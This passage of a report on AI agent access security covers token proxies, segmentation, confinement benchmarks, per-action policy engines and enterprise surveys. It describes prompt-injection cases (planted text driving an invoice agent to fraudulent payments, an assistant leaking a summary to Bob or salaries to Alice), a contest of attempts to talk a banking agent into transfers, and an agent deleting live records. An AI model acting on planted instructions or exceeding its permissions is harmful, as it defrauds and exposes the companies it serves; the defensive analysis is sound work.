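1. The agent asks the proxy to add a web domain. Its request contains no Railway token.
2. The proxy checks the request against its rules, which allow changes to domains.
3. The proxy adds the token, forwards the request to Railway and returns the answer to the agent.
4. The agent asks to delete a volume. No rule allows this, so the proxy refuses and Railway never receives the request.

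Here the proxy restricts which operations the agent can perform, which the token did not do. MiniScope, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, handles an agent's requests this way throughout a session. The proxy's rules matter as much as hiding the token, because a proxy that adds the token to every request lets the agent do everything the token permits. The agent also must not have another copy of the token or another route to the service.

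### Counting what one account can reach

Suppose a company has twelve services, four each for sales, finance and engineering. An agent starts in one of them, with each equally likely, and can use any credential it finds there.

If one account opens all twelve, the agent can reach twelve services wherever it starts. If each department has its own account and no credentials for the others, it can reach only four. Now someone creates a key that opens all the sales and finance services, and stores it in both departments. An agent that starts in either can reach eight services, while one that starts in engineering can still reach only four. The average is

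(8 × 8 + 4 × 4) / 12 ≈ 6.7

If finance and engineering also shared a key, no separation would remain, because an agent in sales could use the existing key to get into finance and find the key to engineering there.

| Arrangement | From sales | From finance | From engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account for everything | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three separate groups | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
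| One key shared by sales and finance | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 |
| A further key shared by finance and engineering | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each of the two keys opens only eight services, so anyone who reviewed the keys separately would miss that together they open all twelve. The count also gives every service equal weight, though losing payroll would be worse than losing the canteen menu.

Replit had a shared key of this kind. On its older system, a user who copied an app also copied the address and password of its database, so the two apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after the Lemkin incident.

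### What confinement blocks and what it breaks

Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound, which limits what MCP servers can access. Each server has a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and other resources it may use, much like the permissions an Android app declares. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything not on the list, without requiring changes to the server's code.

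The researchers collected the 296 most popular servers and generated manifests automatically from their source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied confirmed that 80.9% were correct without changes. A missing permission can break the server, and an unnecessary one leaves a security gap.

The researchers also ran several malicious servers, and AgentBound blocked most of the threats. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. But the tests covered only attacks that involve system resources such as files or the network, and left out those that only change what the model concludes. Bühler and colleagues also acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse of permitted access.

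Confinement can have much greater drawbacks when the agent itself has to work inside it. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, with three attempts at each. They worked first with no restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally also with a list of approved network addresses and a mostly read-only file system. The strictest policy lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised costs by 16% to 167%.

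The table shows the agents with the smallest and largest increases in cost. The dollar figures are average costs for one run through all 89 tasks.

| Restrictions | GPT-5.6 Luna, solved | GPT-5.6 Luna, cost | Grok 4.5, solved | Grok 4.5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | $13.28 | 82.0% | $46.20 |
| No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 | 73.0% | $81.59 |
| Network, files and rights | 53.9% | $15.41 | 74.9% | $123.49 |

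Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success for both agents. Adding network and file limits afterwards had little further effect on the number of tasks solved, but it raised Grok's bill by half. Many companies already deny administrator rights to ordinary staff, so an agent's score on an unrestricted benchmark may be a poor guide to its performance at work.

Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbids. They make up 7.9% of the set, so they account for at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss. For another 32 tasks, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, but the researchers found one that did. Agents often failed to find such alternatives and ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. Nobody had told them about the restrictions, so they learned of them only through error messages. A company might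 save some of this effort by telling its agents the limits in advance, but the experiment did not test that. It also included no attacks, so it measured how much the restrictions reduced performance but not how much protection they provided.

### Connections, backups and harm inside a segment

An agent is useful largely because it can combine systems. The report assistant needs the records store, perhaps a hosted analysis service, and the mail system, so a company that puts each in its own segment must open connections between them. With n segments there are up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs to connect, which is 3 for three segments and 66 for twelve. Someone has to write a rule for each connection in use and remove the rule when the work ends.

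People also undo separation when it slows them down. In the Replit forum discussion *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepted the reasons for separate databases but found them "a little annoying" during rapid development. Another suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would restore the arrangement under which Lemkin lost the records.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it, which usually means keeping it in a separate account. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups with the volume, so one request deleted the data and made the backups appear unavailable too. The company also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters.

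Delayed deletion helps when a boundary fails. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, erased them immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. These delays help only if someone notices the deletion in time, and they don't protect against an agent that overwrites records without deleting the database. To recover those records, the company needs a history of changes like the one that saved Lemkin's data.

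Delay does not prevent disclosure, and a boundary between systems does not stop a disclosure that never crosses it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that checking permissions call by call cannot detect sensitive content in an ordinary message to an approved destination. If the report assistant may read salaries and may write to Alice, it can send Alice the salaries using only requests that the network, the container and the mail account allow. To catch this, a proxy would have to check the text as well as the recipient. The same tests also found that strict permissions derived from a model solution can block legitimate variations of a task.

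## How the four layers work together and what they miss

Secret scanning, just-in-time issuance, monitoring and segmentation use different information and act at different times, so an attack that gets past one layer may still fail at another.

| Layer | Information it needs | When it acts | Failure it limits | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | Where keys might be, what they look like and who owns them | Before misuse, if the owner revokes the key in time | Theft of lasting keys left in code, files or chat | Misuse of credentials that nobody exposed |
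| Just-in-time issuance | Which agent is asking and what access it should get | When a task needs access | Later use of a stolen credential | Misuse by the genuine agent, whoever is steering it |
| Monitoring | Complete logs and a record of each identity's normal behaviour | During the action or afterwards | Theft that lasts long enough for someone to respond | Harm that resembles ordinary work or takes only seconds |
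| Segmentation | Which systems the work requires and how they connect | When a program tries to cross a boundary | Spread of the damage to other systems | Harm inside a segment or over a permitted connection |

The layers also depend on one another. Short-lived tokens give little protection while an old key to the same service remains in a settings file, and a single stray key can connect two segments that were meant to be separate. Agents that share a key share one monitoring profile, so a theft through one agent may look like another agent's routine work.

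### An invoice agent under the Coalition's guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) matches the controls to what an agent can do and how much harm it could cause. Engineers from companies including Google, Amazon, IBM and Meta contributed to the paper, and the industry group's steering committee approved it in March.

An agent that answers questions from public documents needs only a narrow account, an entry in the company's register of agents and basic logs. A more capable agent working on low-risk internal data also needs short-lived tokens and anomaly detection. Under the guidance, a simple agent that reads sensitive data needs credentials limited to one task and strict separation of the data. Agents that handle money, administer systems or process personal data need the full set of controls, including human approval. The report assistant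 probably belongs in this last group, because it plans its own steps and sends company data outside.

The guidance illustrates the four layers with an agent that reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and pays small bills by itself. The agent has separate short-lived credentials for the document store, the purchase orders and the payment service, and it can only read the purchase orders. An example rule allows a payment only if the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, the agent and the user have the right roles, and a risk score is below 70. If monitoring detects a sudden rise in payments to a new supplier, security staff can narrow the agent's access or require a person to approve every payment.

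In one of the guidance's failure scenarios, planted text directs an invoice agent with broad write access to change supplier records and start fraudulent payments. Under this design, the payment service would refuse to pay an unapproved supplier. But a second copy of a genuine 4,900 invoice from an approved supplier could satisfy the whole rule. The agent should notice the duplicate when it checks the purchase orders, though planted text could mislead it about that too.

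The Coalition for Secure AI recommends adopting the controls in three phases. A company first registers its agents, gets rid of shared accounts and starts logging every action. It then gives higher-risk agents short-lived tokens and rules that depend on the task. Delegation across organisations and continuous re-evaluation come last. This order makes sense because monitoring and revocation work better once each agent has its own identity. However, the coalition also allows groups of collaborating agents to share a service account, which isn't fully consistent with getting rid of shared accounts. It recommends keeping credentials in a secrets manager and out of the agent's software, but says little about finding leaked keys.

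### Why the percentages do not simply multiply

Suppose each of the four layers stops 80% of attacks, independently of the others. The share that gets past all four is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

Now suppose that every attack hijacks a genuine agent and uses its valid authority. There is no leaked key for a scanner to find, and the authorisation server issues fresh tokens as usual. Only monitoring and segmentation can still help, so the share becomes

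0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

That is 25 times as many attacks getting through, even though each layer works as well as before. If half of all attacks were hijackings, about 2.1% of all attacks would get through, and nearly all of those would be hijackings.

These figures are illustrative, and 80% is not a measured rate for any layer. It is generous for the message to Bob. The assistant needs its connection to the mail service, so segmentation does not stop the message, and monitoring is the only layer left. If monitoring caught 80% of such messages, 20% would get through. Zavrak's detector caught only 37% of the attacks that changed nothing but the request, and at that rate 63% would get through.

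The layers can also fail together for the same reason. Suppose that one attack in ten goes through an agent that the company doesn't know it has, and that none of the layers covers this agent. Then the share that gets through is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016 ≈ 10.1%

Raising every layer from 80% to 90% would lower this figure only to about 10.0%, whereas finding and covering the unknown agent would return the figure to 0.16%. The calculation also counts each attack as either stopped or not, though segmentation often confines an attack to one system without stopping it there.

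### Checking each action before it runs

The assistant can send the summary to Bob even when all four layers work as designed, because none of them compares the message with what the employee asked for.

One remedy is to check every action against a fixed rule just before it happens. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes such a system, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits. In the report task, the check could work like this:

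1. The language model asks to send a message and supplies the recipient and the text.
2. The software that runs the agent holds the request and passes it to a separate policy engine.
3. The engine checks that the passport is valid and covers sending mail, then applies the company's rules. One of these might accept only recipients on an approved list.
4. The engine allows or denies the request and signs a record of the decision. The message goes out only if the engine allows it. If the engine is unavailable, the answer is no.

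The engine contains no language model, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. The planted instruction can lead the assistant to write to Bob, but it can't change the list.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest, where participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it should have refused. At the easiest level, the policy allowed almost any transfer, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total, the model's own judgement stopped the transfer because it never requested one. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, the policy was strict and none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

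If those attempts were independent, zero successes in 879 would put the true success rate below about 0.34% with 95% confidence. But the same people could try repeatedly, so the attempts may not have been independent, and participants chose their own level, so the comparison was not randomised. The paper also describes the strict policy in two different ways. In one description, the policy granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, in which case no transfer could have succeeded, however persuasive the participant. In the other, it allowed transfers to approved recipients within limits.

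Either way, the contest is good evidence that no one got past the engine by talking to the model. It did not test whether the agent could still do useful work under the strict policy, and a policy that refused every transfer would also prevent fraud. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's cloud service, not counting network time, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine. An agent that makes 200 calls would spend about 11 seconds on the cloud checks, which is short compared with the time the model takes.

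The engine checks each call separately, so several small payments can together exceed what the user intended. It doesn't examine content, so it would also let the assistant send the salaries to Alice. The version tested had no rules for passing authority from one agent to another, and the option to refer a decision to a person existed only in the specification. An intruder who controls the software that runs the agent can skip the check.

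Zhou and Zhang describe systems that address some of these gaps. ToolFence checks where the sensitive values in a request came from, so a company could accept a recipient's address from its directory and reject one from a retrieved record. CaMeL tracks which data went into each value and checks the rules for that data when the agent calls a tool. With the right labels, it could keep salary figures out of a message to Alice, even though she is an approved recipient.

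Someone still has to turn the employee's purpose into rules, and "include only what Alice needs" is much harder to write as a rule than "only Alice may receive the report". Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that lists the data a call may access, who may receive it and what the call may change. A policy engine could then compare the contract with the user's permission. The contract would need updating whenever the tool changed, for example if a summarising tool started sending documents to an outside model.

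### Resources an agent acquires along the way

The rules above cover actions with tools the agent already has. But an agent may also open an account, rent a computer or start another agent, and each of these can give it powers nobody considered at the start.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent whose task allows it to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The agent places the order within budget, but the provider delivers a computer with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A check on the purchase would not catch this excess authority, because the order itself was within the task's limits.

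Spending limits do not solve this. Four agents could each sign up for a free service when the task allows only one sign-up, and a refund returns the money but might not cancel the credential that came with the purchase.

Zhu and Wang propose that a broker quarantine each new resource. The broker reads the resource's actual configuration from the provider and works out what the resource would let the agent do. It releases the resource only if those powers, combined with everything the task already has, stay within the approved limits. For example, a company could let an agent access sensitive data or publish, but never both. The agent never receives the underlying credential, and the broker checks again each time the agent uses the resource.

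The researchers tested the design on 60 cases, and it accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The tests involved no language model or outside provider. Because the researchers wrote the cases to test their own rules, the results show that the program follows those rules, but not how well it would handle a real cloud provider's incomplete or ambiguous records.

The researchers also checked 32 items from four published agent and commerce protocols and one benchmark for 39 pieces of information that their broker needs, such as who benefits from a resource and how to revoke it. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were missing. The list comes from the researchers' own design, so another design might need less. Still, a broker could not rely on today's protocol messages alone and would have to get much of the information from each provider.

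Zhu and Wang describe a more modest standard, version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. It defines the messages that a separate "Guardian" program uses to inspect an agent's tool requests and results and to intervene. The Guardian's operator still has to supply the rules.

### What companies have deployed

Surveys suggest that many companies lack even the basic parts of this arrangement. Most of the surveys have sponsors that sell related products.

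*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about their practices. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for the security company Cequence. According to TechInformed, the respondents' organisations all had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a third survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, and includes comments from an executive at Illumio, which sells segmentation software.

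| Practice | Share of respondents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Give every agent its own identity | About a third | Pogorelec |
| Require unique identities and enforce the rule | 54.5% | Mascellino |
| Limit agents to least privilege | 32.7% | Mascellino |
| Check an agent's authority when it acts | 34.2% | Mascellino |
| Monitor what agents do | Under a quarter | Pogorelec |
| Can audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Zorz |
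| Can contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32.2% | Mascellino |
| Have a process for retiring agents | 9% | Pogorelec |

The two figures on identity differ partly because the EMA survey covered only large organisations. Security leaders may also describe the official policy, while developers describe what happens in practice. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only about a third limited agents to least privilege.

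Better organisation does not always fix this. Postman found that companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to keep a list of their agents and give each one an identity. Yet 43.2% of these companies also let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't design their APIs first. Pogorelec notes that the better-organised companies run many more agents.

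Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, give more detail on credentials. Aembit, which sells access management for software, paid for the first, which had 228 responses. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 52% of organisations in that survey identified agents through a workload or application identity and 43% used shared service accounts. The shares overlap because an organisation can do both. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% cannot clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity. In the second survey, which the identity company Strata sponsored, 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, the Cloud Security Alliance reports.

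There are fewer figures on segmentation. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that 30% of companies put high-risk agents in a sandbox and that the share drops to 20% at companies with at least 1,000 employees. This is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the other evidence.

Unknown agents, like the one in the earlier calculation, are also a common problem. In the EMA survey, 47% of organisations could not reliably list all their agents, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Companies had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and many of those agents still had credentials and access to live systems.

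Respondents to the survey that Zorz covers mostly agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says this is because it is hard to know in advance what a new agent will need. Companies postpone the limits until they understand the agent better, and then rarely go back to set them.

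### Stopgap or permanent need

Some of what the layers do makes up for the lack of a standard. Monitors, for example, have to infer an agent's purpose from its past behaviour. NHIMG's *How should security teams adopt standards for AI agent access?* says there is "no universal standard for this yet" and recommends layered control in the meantime. If every mail service supported a standard way to limit recipients, it could reject the message to Bob by itself.

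But a standard would not prevent many of the failures. People would still paste keys into chat, and an employee could still approve the wrong recipient. Replit's agent deleted live records because development and production shared a database, and no token format would have separated them. Similarly, banks and shops have long agreed on how to express an amount and a payee, yet banks still look for fraud and limit spending on each card.

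The Coalition for Secure AI also treats the layers as permanent. Its guidance builds on OAuth, SPIFFE and other existing standards, and still requires monitoring and separate checks at each service. Uchibeke argues for a somewhat different set of layers (the model's training, checks before each action, sandboxes and later evaluation) and says removing any one leaves a gap.

The case for permanent layers is stronger, because theft, mistakes and faulty software can occur whatever format permissions take. A standard would still make the layers more effective. If each token included the task, a monitor could compare an action with that task instead of with last month's activity, and a proxy would not have to translate every permission itself.

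Practitioners seem to want visibility more than standards. Help Net Security reports that 52% of respondents to the Aembit survey chose seeing agents' actions in real time among the capabilities that would most help them use more agents safely, while 30% chose standard authentication methods. That second option was about authentication, though, so the result is weak evidence of how much they would value a common way to express permissions.

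### Revocation and audit between companies

Revocation and audit suffer most from the missing standard when work crosses from one company to another, because no administrator can configure both sides.

Suppose the reviewing agent belongs to an outside firm and uses a second firm's fact-checking agent, which reads documents in a third firm's archive. Each firm accepts tokens that last ten minutes, and an agent can exchange a valid token for a fresh one at the next firm. The employee cancels the report at noon. If the reviewing agent received its token just before then, it can still get a new token for the fact-checker at 12:09. The fact-checker can then get one for the archive at 12:18, and that token works until 12:28, almost half an hour after the cancellation.

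If no token could outlast the one it came from, all access would end by 12:10. Hardt's AAuth has such a rule, but all three firms would have to follow it. A shared revocation message could end access sooner if each firm could tell which of its tokens belonged to the cancelled task.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that revoking a delegation should also revoke every delegation derived from it. For agents outside a company's control, though, the coalition asks the company only to limit the scope and lifetime of the authority it delegates.

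Withdrawing an agent's access is harder when its tasks overlap. If two employees send work to the same reviewing agent and only one cancels, the agent should keep the access it needs for the other's work. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that records delegations as a graph and keeps an agent's access as long as at least one valid path to the agent remains. Separate companies could do this only if they described their delegations in compatible ways.

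Firms also need to reply to a revocation message. Zhou and Zhang point out that some services can cancel a request they have already accepted, some can recognise a repeated request, and some can report whether a request went through. Many can do only some of these things. The employee's company therefore needs each firm to report whether it cancelled the work, had already finished it or doesn't know.

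Customers care about being able to revoke an agent's access centrally. Okta's *Survey* on agent security found that the most frequently cited benefit of Cross App Access was the ability to cut off an agent across all connected applications. Okta sells and promotes that protocol, and the benefit covers only applications that support it.

Audit has a similar problem. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each log entry to include the agent, the user, the action, the decision with its reason, and an identifier shared by all events in the same task. Established log formats have no agreed place for some agent-specific details, such as the delegation path, so the guidance puts them in extension fields for now. Two firms can follow this advice and still give the same fact different names. If the archive also assigns its own task identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time, which becomes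 guesswork when hundreds of agents are active in the same minute.

The investigator also needs each firm's permission to see its logs. That protects other customers' data but makes the company depend on its suppliers for evidence about its own agent. In the interview with Zorz, Nandakumara says that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for what it does. If the summary reaches Bob through an outside agent, the employee's company may have to use several other firms' records to explain how that happened. Just over 46% of the organisations in the EMA survey could not easily produce a complete 30-day record even for one of their own agents.
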